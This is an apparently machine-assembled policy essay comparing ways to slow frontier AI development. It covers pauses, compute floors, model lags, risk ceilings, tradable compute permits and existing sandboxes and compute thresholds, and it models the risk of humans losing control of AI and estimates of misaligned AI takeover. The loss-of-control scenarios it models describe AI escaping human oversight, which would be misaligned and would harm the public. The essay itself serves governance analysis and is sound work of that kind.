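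These estimates measure the length of the delay, but in Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory the value of a delay depends on what people learn or fix during it. In the two-period example, holding back is worth less than a fiftieth as much when the chance of decisive news is 10% as when news is certain. A four-month delay could therefore be valuable if tests are good at finding dangers, but much less so if they are not. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and favours a pause followed by negotiations with China.

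Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait on its own. Häggström calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would gain only 84 days, even if research stopped during each wait. Competition probably explains much of Anthropic's reluctance. According to Parekh, Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If only one company waited 90 days, it could lose most of its lead with a single model. A law would remove this disadvantage among American companies, but a much longer wait would also use up their lead over Chinese ones.

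## Compute floors, model lags and risk ceilings compared in one model

Amodei's waiting period would delay one use of a company's newest model by two or three months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, had suggested a nine-month delay of the same kind, along with three other ways to slow the leading American developers. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares versions of all four in one economic model. Its numbers depend on guesses about how dangerous AI will be and how well safety research works, so the model is more useful for showing how a limit on risk differs from a limit on research resources.

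### Four rules and how a developer could get round them

The simplest rule is a pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to run finished models (inference) for outside customers, leaving none to train a stronger model until the pause ended. Auditors would have to check that no compute was training or improving a model. Companies could still prepare by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap while the government prepares a rule that allows some training.

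Compute floors would require a company to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research. The company could use the other 5% to develop stronger models and would keep all the profit from them. Auditors with the same access as senior employees would check where the compute went. A company might evade the customer floor by having an outside firm generate training data and send it back, so the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

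The safety floor is harder to police, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and most of the code from research that uses this compute, instead of asking auditors to separate safety work from capability work. A company that used the compute to improve capability would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies would then be reluctant to use their most valuable methods in safety experiments, which could make the experiments less relevant. The project therefore proposes starting the floor at about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works.

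Both floors are percentages, so a company limited to a small research share could also regain its speed by buying more chips, as Gan notes. With ten times the compute, a 5% share would equal half of the company's current compute. A limit on the amount of compute, such as tradable permits, would prevent this.

Under a model lag, a company could use an AI model in its research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. It could still build a stronger model and sell it at once, but it would have to wait before using that model to help build the next one. The rule would burden companies little if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so sceptics might accept it. Auditors would have to examine how the company used AI internally and decide which uses counted as AI research. Exceptions for safety work would tempt companies to relabel other work as safety work. A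 reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post adds that it is hard to define when training ends.

A risk ceiling would limit the danger directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a maximum, for example 1% a month. It could advance as fast as it liked while the estimate stayed below that maximum, so it would gain from safer designs and better monitoring. The assessors would need employee-level access and the ability to forecast how future models would behave. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. A 1% monthly risk is also very high. If three companies each ran it for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42%.

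The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, move to either the floors or the lag, and introduce the ceiling when assessors were ready. It considers a well-run ceiling the best of the four. It objects to fixed floors mainly because they gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. It argues that time gained later would be more valuable because the models would be more dangerous and better at safety research. Gan's results give some reason to doubt this.

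### One developer dividing its compute

Gan follows a single developer from the point at which AI can do all of software engineering to the point at which it outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. The technology level F rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The developer's compute, K, doubles every six months, and the developer divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. If x is the share for capability research, the speed of progress is

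φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses a model at level F. It rises tenfold from start to end because better models help build their successors. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed.

The danger comes from two sources. Running a model is dangerous for as long as it continues, because the model has more chances to act against its developer's intentions. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave, and in this model that danger depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces both dangers. The hazard, meaning the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, is

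[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where h(F) is the danger of running a model at level F for a month and k(F) is the danger per unit of progress.

A developer that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also runs a dangerous model at that level for longer. Whether slowing down helps on balance depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

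Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example. In that example, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that humans permanently lose control of AI. The AI Futures Project also assumes that a good system of risk ceilings would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger.

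All these inputs are judgments, and other people's estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%.

### Fixed dates or a fixed monthly risk

Compute floors fix x, and the formula for speed does not contain S, so the developer reaches each level on the same date whether safety research works well or badly. Only the risk varies. Under a ceiling, the developer has to slow down more if safety research works badly to keep the monthly risk within the limit, so the dates vary. Gan compares the choice between a floor and a ceiling to Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities.

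The delay caused by a risk ceiling can vary widely with the productivity of safety research. Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6% each. If safety research is as productive as assumed, this ceiling delays development by 12 months. At half that productivity the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52. Floors that leave 7.7% of compute for capability research and reserve 25% for safety delay development by 12 months in all three cases.

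Long delays could use up the American lead over China, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan therefore adds a deadline to the ceiling. The developer must also promise to reach every level no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

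The total risk can be high even when the monthly risk is limited. A developer that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for the 30 months the deadline allows would run a total risk of 77%, slightly more than at full speed.

### When a regulator can promise both

With no safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve that hazard almost six times to bring it down to the ceiling. Even with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, so this takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, no rule can both meet the deadline and keep the hazard within the ceiling.

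This is only a minimum, because it leaves no compute for building the final model. To find a productivity that is certainly enough, Gan constructs a policy that puts safety research first. The developer devotes all its compute to safety for 12 months. Its compute quadruples in that time, so an eighth of it now equals the half it would have used for capability research a year earlier. The developer can use that eighth to repeat the full-speed path a year late and keep the other seven eighths on safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a policy that works nor rules one out.

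In terms of monthly progress, the regulator cannot guarantee the two promises if a month of ordinary safety research might remove less than about 4.8% of later danger, but it can if it is sure that a month of research removes at least 5.8%.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves a total risk of 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The whole loss comes early, because they receive no services for the first 30 months, and the five-year figure is low only because services grow so quickly afterwards. A regulator that could be sure of the full assumed productivity could choose a policy with the same 8% risk and a much smaller loss for customers. The developer would spend 7.5 months on safety first and then keep serving customers while it developed the final model. Customers would lose 4.1% of services over five years, though about half of those in the first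 two years.

The two thresholds don't depend on the 75% figure. If the full-speed risk is only 5% and the regulator lowers the ceiling to match, the thresholds remain at 0.57 and 0.69. They depend much more on whether early safety research still applies to later models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the same policy needs 1.07 times the assumed productivity. The thresholds and the loss of services also depend on how long the whole process takes. When Gan assumes that full-speed development takes 36 months, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the loss of five-year services rises to 43%.

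### Rules that lower the total risk and rules that raise it

Gan then compares six rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Five are set to use the full 12 months of delay. The sixth, a safety floor, moves compute from customers to safety without slowing capability research. The table shows the total risk in five of the ten cases. At full speed, the risk is 75% in all of them.

| Rule | Safety research as assumed | Half as productive | Productivity triples as models improve | Half of early knowledge lost | A fifth of safety compute also advances capability |
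|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 16% | 40% | 12% | 28% | 16% |
| Pause, research compute moved to safety | 20% | 40% | 20% | 33% | 26% |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 67% | 62% | 66% | 63% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 96% | 10% | 77% | 99% |
| Model lag | 68% | 81% | 56% | 75% | 68% |
| Safety floor only | 46% | 60% | 39% | 54% | 47% |

Compute floors and the pause for safety research substantially lower the risk in all ten cases. The risk ceiling raises it in four cases and the model lag in three, although one of those three increases is negligible.

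The ceiling does badly because it takes effect late. At full speed the developer stays below it for the first 13 months, so the rule changes nothing while models are weak. The developer then slows down with a dangerous model already running and spends many months just under the limit. If safety research is weak, those months can add up to more danger than moving through them faster would have caused. The lag also causes most of its delay near the end, when the newest model is furthest ahead of the one the developer may use.

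Floors slow development from the start, when running the current model for another month adds little danger and anything researchers learn makes every later model safer. Under Gan's assumptions, an extra month of ordinary safety research at the beginning removes about 8% of the total hazard, but an extra month after month 16 increases the hazard.

The AI Futures Project's argument for slowing down late is strongest when better models make safety research much more productive. If productivity triples, the ceiling does better than the floors, but only by 10% to 12%. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the ceiling does worse by 96% to 40%. A regulator that did not know which case applied would have good reason to choose the floors.

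However, the comparison puts the ceiling at a disadvantage because Gan assumes that the developer does nothing about the limit until reaching it. A developer that planned ahead would do safety research early, as in the policy that starts with a year of safety research. At the assumed productivity, that policy meets the same ceiling with a total risk of 2% instead of 65%. A ceiling's effect therefore depends heavily on how companies comply. Gan notes that a limit on the risk accumulated over the whole period would control the total directly.

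Much of the floors' success also comes from the extra safety research they require. The safety floor alone lowers the risk to 46% without any delay, while the lag leaves safety research at its usual 5% of compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that a lag could be combined with a safety floor, which would be a fairer test. Gan's lag is also 21 months in the main case, because nine months would not use up the year of delay.

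The ceiling's result in the table also depends on Gan's choice to hold the full-speed risk at 75% even when safety research is weak. If weak research instead makes full speed more dangerous, halving the productivity of safety research raises the full-speed risk to 94%. The original ceiling lowers that risk to 88%, but the developer then finishes almost 33 months late, far beyond the deadline.

If safety research achieves nothing, the compute floors raise the risk by 5 percentage points and the model lag raises it by 17, because the developer spends longer running each model and learns nothing from it. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by about 5 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model that keeps running is already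 dangerous. The benefit of an early pause also depends on the assumption that the danger from training grows only in proportion to the speed of progress. If a sudden burst of progress is more dangerous than that, even an early pause could raise the risk.

### Rivals, customers and auditors

The model idealises competition and enforcement by assuming one developer that always obeys the rule, assessors who measure the hazard correctly, and a foreign rival that only sets a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and races at full speed. The table shows the risk that either country causes a catastrophe.

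| Leader's rule | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 97% |
| Compute floors (5% capability research, 25% safety) | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause for safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the lag do badly in the first column because the leader slows down late, which lets the rival catch up while both countries have dangerous models. The second column shows a more serious limit of domestic rules in general. If a rival's AI remains dangerous after the leader has finished safely, no rule that binds only the leader removes most of the risk. The floors still reduce the risk, but a rule that looked very effective for one developer now leaves a catastrophe likely.

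Competition among domestic companies also affects what a rule can achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three racing companies would finish in 18 months, but would take 69 months if they agreed on the research share that was best for them as a group. Requiring each company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, without limiting capability research, lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%. Each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead. This supports setting compute floors for both customers and safety, because together they limit how much compute a company can put into the race.

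A 70% customer floor would be a drastic change for at least one frontier developer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the developer's 2026 accounts, in which at most 27% of spending on compute went to serving paying customers. If its compute is divided in the same way as its spending, the developer would have to raise the customers' share to 70%, leaving chips idle if it could not find enough customers. Based on these accounts, Gan finds that customers would lose less if extra safety compute came from capability research than if it came directly from their share, even though better models would be delayed.

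Enforcement would also need legal powers that auditors don't have. Another comment on the AI Futures Project's post points out that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic, the closest existing example, is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it just when an audit was about to restrict its training. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends developing verification technology now, but encouraging companies to move resources towards customers and safety only after their automated research passes a defined danger threshold. Waiting would avoid slowing useful work too early, but on Gan's assumptions a threshold set too high would miss the months when safety research is most valuable.

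Weak auditing would do more damage to a risk ceiling than to compute floors. An auditor can check whether a company used 5% or 15% of its compute for capability research, and the AI Futures Project argues that bribery is easier to catch when the rule is this clear. It is hard to prove that an assessor who put the risk at 0.9% a month should have put it at 3%. Compute floors are therefore the safer rule to start with until risk estimates are more reliable. Meanwhile, assessors could test their methods before companies' plans depend on them.

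## Tradable permits for compute

A cap on total compute would stop companies from getting round compute floors by buying more chips. Under cap-and-trade, a government fixes the total, divides it into permits and lets companies trade them. The European Union, China, California and South Korea already run such schemes for greenhouse gases. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, includes one for compute as part of a plan to delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way). Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes another to save energy and help smaller companies compete.

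### How cap-and-trade works

The regulator sets a yearly limit on compute, say 8 units, and creates 8 permits. It auctions them or gives them away, and companies then buy and sell them. At the end of the year, each company must hand over one permit for every unit it used, and a company that has too few pays a penalty.

Suppose a leading developer that has used x units of compute values another unit at 10 − x, while a follower values it at 6 − x. Without a cap, they use 10 and 6 units. If the regulator gives each of them 4 permits, the leader values one more unit at about 6, while the follower values its last one at about 2. The follower therefore sells permits to the leader until both value another unit equally, at a price of 4.

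| | Permits received | Compute used | Change in value of compute | Payment for permits | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4 | 6 | +10 | pays 8 | 2 |
| Follower | 4 | 2 | −6 | receives 8 | 2 |

Trade moves 2 units to the higher bidder, and the total stays at 8. The regulator could instead give all the permits to the leader, which would sell 2 of them, or auction them for 4 each. The developers would end up with the same compute in each case, but the allocation method determines who gets the money.

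A developer that uses a free permit gives up the 4 it could have earned by selling it. Each developer therefore faces a marginal tax of 4, while the two together face a quota. If every unit turned out to be worth 2 more than expected, a fixed tax of 4 would let total use rise to 12, whereas the permit scheme would keep the total at 8 and the permit price would rise to 6. A fixed total is useful if harm rises steeply with total use, as in Weitzman's argument for quotas. But unlike the adaptive sandbox, the scheme charges for steps below the limit, so it can discourage a developer from work that society wants.

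The penalty also has to be high. If it were 3 per missing permit, nobody would pay more than 3 for a permit, and the developers would use 10 units between them. The regulator can avoid this by setting the penalty well above any likely price, or by making the developer hand over the missing permits later as well as pay the penalty.

### The permits in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario to recommend a policy it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Companies make their AI research public, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

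The agreement also limits how fast the physical economy behind AI can grow. Under the main terms, quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, participating countries confine AI-enabled industry to monitored special economic zones and cap the growth of their total robot and compute production at fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Companies want so many more robots than the cap allows that a permit for one costs about $200,000. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives a tighter limit of one doubling a year. Over three years, the total could grow 64-fold under the first limit but only 8-fold under the second.

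The commentary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a scenario in which governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend, worth $45,000 in 2032. This fits the permit price, since selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs, so the dividend replaces most people's wages. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* mentions a dividend of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. A $45,000 dividend growing by 80% a year, roughly the scenario's rate of economic growth, would reach $1 million in a little over five years. A dividend this large would give voters a strong reason to keep the scheme, but it could also tempt a government to choose the cap that raises the most money.

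The cap works only if governments know where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. Auditors would work in chip factories, and at least 98.5% of chips would be at audited sites. Ordinary consumer hardware would be exempt at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of this hardware seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, Plan A would extend the permits to it, redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or do both.

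Even a small unaudited share of chips becomes a large amount of compute as the total grows. If 1.5% of chips still escaped audit in 2032, that share of the American cap would equal 75 million H100s. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI needs at least 120,000 H100s to answer all its users' prompts. The project replies in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that a secret laboratory would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement, and would struggle to stay hidden. This argument depends on auditors finding a growing proportion of the chips as production expands.

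Dividing the cap between countries may be harder than enforcing it. *Plan A by AI 2040* finds no obvious basis for a compromise on robots, because a limit per person would reduce China's lead and the United States would object to caps based on existing numbers. Between companies, the initial division affects only who gets paid, because they can trade permits afterwards. But rival governments might refuse to sell permits to each other, and then the initial division would also determine how much compute and how many robots each country had.

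The total may also be too high. The researcher Tom Davidson worries that if the agreement collapsed after years of growth in compute, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than without an agreement. The reviewer is less sure, because researchers would also have learned more about controlling AI by then. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post would restrict the supply of chips much more tightly, and thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

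### A scheme to save energy

Bornstein and Bedi are concerned with carbon emissions, a more immediate harm. They estimate that OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day, emitting about 350 tons of carbon dioxide. Their scheme covers only inference for customers, because they fear that a cap on development would damage research. It therefore does not directly limit the training of more capable models.

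Companies would receive their allowances free, since they might otherwise move abroad. The allowance, measured in units of power, is

A = O × B × C,

where O is the number of computations the company performs, B is a benchmark for power used per computation, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can lower to punish violations or monopolistic behaviour. Suppose C is 1. A company that exactly meets the benchmark can carry on as before, while one that uses half as much power per computation needs only half its allowance and can sell the rest.

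Under this formula, companies receive more allowances if they all perform more computations, so the total isn't fixed and the scheme is closer to a tradable efficiency standard than to a cap. It also rewards the wrong kind of efficiency. A company that learned to answer the same questions with half the computations would eventually receive half the allowances, even though Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for matching leading models at a fraction of the computing cost.

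In their model, a company that performs x computations has a performance loss of x^(−k) and pays a for each computation, where k describes how quickly more computation improves performance. The company does best at

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If permits trade at a price b, each computation costs a + b, and the best choice falls to

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and both costs at 0.01, the company's use falls from 10 to about 7.1, however many free permits it has. Bornstein and Bedi also find that a company with enough free permits is better off than before. In this case it needs more than about 8.3 permits, so that it can sell enough to make up for its lower use.

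They assume the permit price, though, when they should derive it from the cap. If all companies are identical and each receives 10 permits, nobody needs to buy any, so the price is zero and use does not fall. If each receives 7.1, the price is 0.01, but nobody has permits to spare and every company is slightly worse off. A company can gain from the scheme only at the expense of those that buy its permits.

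Compute use also falls much less if companies expect their current use to increase their future allowances. If next year's allowance covers 90% of the computations a company performs this year, each computation uses one permit now and adds 0.9 of a permit to next year's allowance. Ignoring the delay, a permit price of 0.01 then has the same effect as a charge of 0.001, and use falls by about 5% instead of 29%.

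### When equal permits cover unequal harm

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so a regulator does not need to care which companies buy the permits. Compute may be different, because the first developer to reach a new capability creates a danger that nobody has studied, and a developer that repeats the achievement a few months later probably adds less. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of a race, a follower's compute adds no danger until it takes the lead.

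Suppose each unit of compute causes harm of 6 when the leader uses it and 1 when the follower does. The companies still gain 4 by trading 2 permits, but the trade increases harm by 10. The table compares several rules for the same two developers.

| Rule | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Value to the companies | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 | 6 | 68 | 66 | 2 |
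| 8 permits, free trade | 6 | 2 | 52 | 38 | 14 |
| 8 permits, at most 5 for each developer | 5 | 3 | 51 | 33 | 18 |
| 4 units each, no trade | 4 | 4 | 48 | 28 | 20 |
| 29 permits, leader needs 6 per unit and follower needs 1 | 4 | 5 | 49.5 | 29 | 20.5 |

Free trade in permits is much better than no cap, but an equal quota for each developer is better than free trade. The last rule does best because each developer pays in proportion to the harm it does. To use it, the regulator would have to know which developer was ahead and how much more dangerous its compute was. If every unit of compute did harm of 4, free trade would beat equal quotas by 4.

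Alternatively, the follower's compute may be more dangerous. A company that is behind may neglect safety to catch up, or release its model's weights to win users. Trade that moved compute to a more careful leader would then reduce the harm.

Plan A avoids part of this problem by making research public. If all developers have the same methods, none is likely to be far ahead. From about 2035, the plan also almost stops AI from becoming more capable, and the permits then mainly control how quickly AI workers and robots spread. A robot that replaces a worker does much the same harm whoever owns it, so the comparison with carbon fits better here than it would for companies racing in secret.

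Trade may also concentrate compute in one company. The developer with the best models can usually earn the most from another unit of compute, so it outbids the others and uses the extra compute to stay ahead. In the example, the leader has 63% of the compute without a cap and 75% with tradable permits. The leader might also buy permits to shut out its rival. The follower's last 2 permits are worth 10 to the follower and 6 to the leader, but the leader would still buy them if removing its competitor were worth more than 4 to it. Bornstein and Bedi expect more competition, because small, efficient companies could sell their spare permits. But power use per computation depends heavily on having the newest chips, which the largest companies can most easily afford.

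Carbon schemes also let companies save unused permits for later years. This does little harm to the climate because carbon dioxide accumulates over decades. But an AI developer that received 4 permits a year and saved half of them for four years could use 12 in the fifth, perhaps for one very large training run. A scheme meant to limit capability should therefore make permits expire.

### Limits, separate permits and price bounds

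A limit for each developer is the simplest remedy for concentration. In the table, it recovers more than half of what free trade loses compared with the best rule. The regulator would have to count compute that a developer rents or uses through subsidiaries and partners.

A regulator could also issue separate permits for each use, with a tight cap on research into stronger models and a loose one on serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar domestic rule, without trade, that would limit such research to 15% of compute. Companies would log how every workload used their chips, and auditors would check the records. In supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%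 for research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that companies could get round almost any limit on research by using compute that nobody effectively monitors. The leading company could also buy most of the research permits, so the regulator might have to ban trade in them.

Governments can also limit how far the permit price moves. They set a floor by refusing to sell permits below a minimum price, and a ceiling by selling extra permits to anyone who will pay the maximum. At either limit, the scheme works like a fixed tax. Suppose the two developers face a floor of 3 and a ceiling of 5. If each unit turns out to be worth 2 more than expected, the price stops at 5 and total use rises to 10. If each is worth 2 less, the price stops at 3 and total use falls to 6.

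A floor and ceiling on the permit price make sense for electricity use or job losses, where a little extra compute does only a little more harm. For catastrophic risks, a floor is still useful because it reduces compute further when doing so turns out to be cheap. A ceiling is dangerous because it would let regulators issue extra permits just when developers had found a valuable use for more compute. It would also be hard to include in an agreement like Plan A, since either country could exceed its cap whenever its own companies bid the price up to the ceiling. Neither a floor nor a ceiling corrects for differences in harm between the leader's compute and the follower's, because both still pay the same price.

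## Sandboxes and compute thresholds already in law

Regulators have limited other risky products for decades. Financial regulators run sandboxes, and drug regulators let human trials expand in stages. The EU and some American states impose duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but no government has yet capped a developer's total compute.

### The UK's financial sandbox

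The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, opened its sandbox in 2016. According to the ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox*, 95 other regulators have since introduced the model, and by 2024 the FCA had accepted 195 firms from more than 630 applications.

New and established firms can apply to the FCA's regulatory sandbox. They have to show that their product is new, ready to test and likely to benefit British consumers, and that they need the FCA's help. The *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* list a dedicated supervisor or a large compliance team as signs that a firm does not need help. The FCA excludes some activities, including taking deposits and underwriting insurance, because they are too complex.

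A test generally lasts up to six months, and the FCA may restrict the number and type of customers the firm serves. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page, the firm still needs authorisation for any regulated activity. The FCA can waive its own rules if they are too burdensome for the test, but it can't waive the law. It can also promise not to discipline the firm over the test, though the firm remains liable to its customers. At the end, the firm submits a report and can apply to have the restrictions lifted.

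The FCA's sandbox works much like a limit that rises with evidence. A new firm can't carry out regulated activities without authorisation, so it starts with a limit of zero customers. The sandbox raises the limit to a small number, and full authorisation removes it. A cap on capability would differ by limiting what a product can do rather than how many people use it.

### Why more investment does not mean less harm

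*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) studied whether the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. Because the FCA admitted firms in successive groups, the study could compare changes in funding after entry with changes at firms that had not entered. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any by about 50%. This was probably because investors knew more about the firms and regulation became cheaper or easier to predict.

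The study is good evidence that sandboxes help firms, but it doesn't show that they protect customers. Investors want to know whether a product will make money and whether the regulator will allow it, so a lender with a profitable but predatory loan would also find it easier to raise money once the FCA had admitted it to the sandbox. To find out whether the sandbox prevents harm, researchers would have to compare complaints and customer losses at sandbox firms with those at similar firms that launched without it.

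The funding result also fits Allen's criticism that regulators became sponsors of the firms they admitted. The FCA judges before the test begins that a product is likely to benefit consumers, assigns the firm a case manager and publishes its name. If the FCA later stopped the product, it would be publicly admitting a mistake. If investors treat entry to the sandbox as an endorsement, it also acts as the kind of subsidy Koh and Sanguanmoo warn against.

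The ScaleUp Institute reports that 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first group moved towards a wider launch. This could mean that the FCA chose firms well or that its tests rarely stop a bad product.

### Drug trials as a limit that widens

American drug trials stop far more products. The table gives the approximate figures that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes for each phase.

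| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | Safety and dose | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years | Effectiveness and side effects | 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | One to four years | Effectiveness and less common side effects | 25–30% |

At these rates, about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. A company must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and wait 30 days before the first human trial. The FDA sees the plan for every trial and can halt the work if the risk to patients is unreasonable, but it doesn't issue a new permit for each phase. The company can sell the drug only after the FDA has reviewed the results and approved it.

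Comparing this 6% with the FCA's 90% exaggerates the difference in strictness, because many drugs fail for being ineffective, while sandbox firms already have a working product. But the FDA has less reason to become a sponsor, because it doesn't have to predict that a drug will help people before letting a company test it, and it expects most drugs to fail.

Even the largest trials can miss rare side effects. One that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 5% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 people, and one that affects one in 10,000 has a 74% chance. Regulators therefore continue to watch for side effects after approval and can withdraw a drug.

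Limiting the number of users works well against harm that each user suffers separately, such as a side effect or bad financial advice, but poorly against an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one user would be enough to cause the harm. For that kind of danger, the regulator has to limit what the model can do or who may use it.

### The AI sandboxes in Article 57

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was August 2026, but The Regulatory Review counted only one national AI sandbox in operation that May. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as 2 August 2027. The amended text, on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, also allows the AI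 Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Commission, to open a sandbox for the whole EU.

A company that enters a sandbox agrees a plan with the national authority that sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods of the work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*. The company then develops or tests its system under supervision for a limited time. According to a clause reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, it faces no fines for breaking the EU AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It remains liable for damage to others, and the authority can suspend the test if a serious risk cannot be reduced.

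These sandboxes do not limit how capable a system can be. Entry is voluntary, and a company that stays outside can develop and sell its system under the Act's ordinary rules. A company that leaves the sandbox may continue its work but loses its protection from fines. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory, by contrast, the limit applies to every developer.

The EU's main aim with sandboxes is to help companies bring new products to market. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a recommendation on sandboxes to the member states' governments. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the recommendation non-binding and interprets it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation. Simplifying regulation may be sensible, but a developer of dangerous models would have little reason to enter a sandbox if it expected stricter supervision there.

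### Thresholds that trigger duties

Compute thresholds apply whether or not a developer volunteers. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. It can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model only if it has evidence of risk beyond the model having crossed the threshold.

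In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that President Trump revoked the order and that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which also used a compute threshold. California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These two laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't limit the size of training runs.

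A compute threshold works like a fixed tax on crossing it, because developers incur a compliance cost at that point but no further tax for additional compute on either side. It might persuade a small developer to stop just below the threshold, but it would hardly restrain a company whose next model is worth billions.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute only to select models for closer scrutiny. Compute suits this purpose because a regulator can estimate it before training and verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs.

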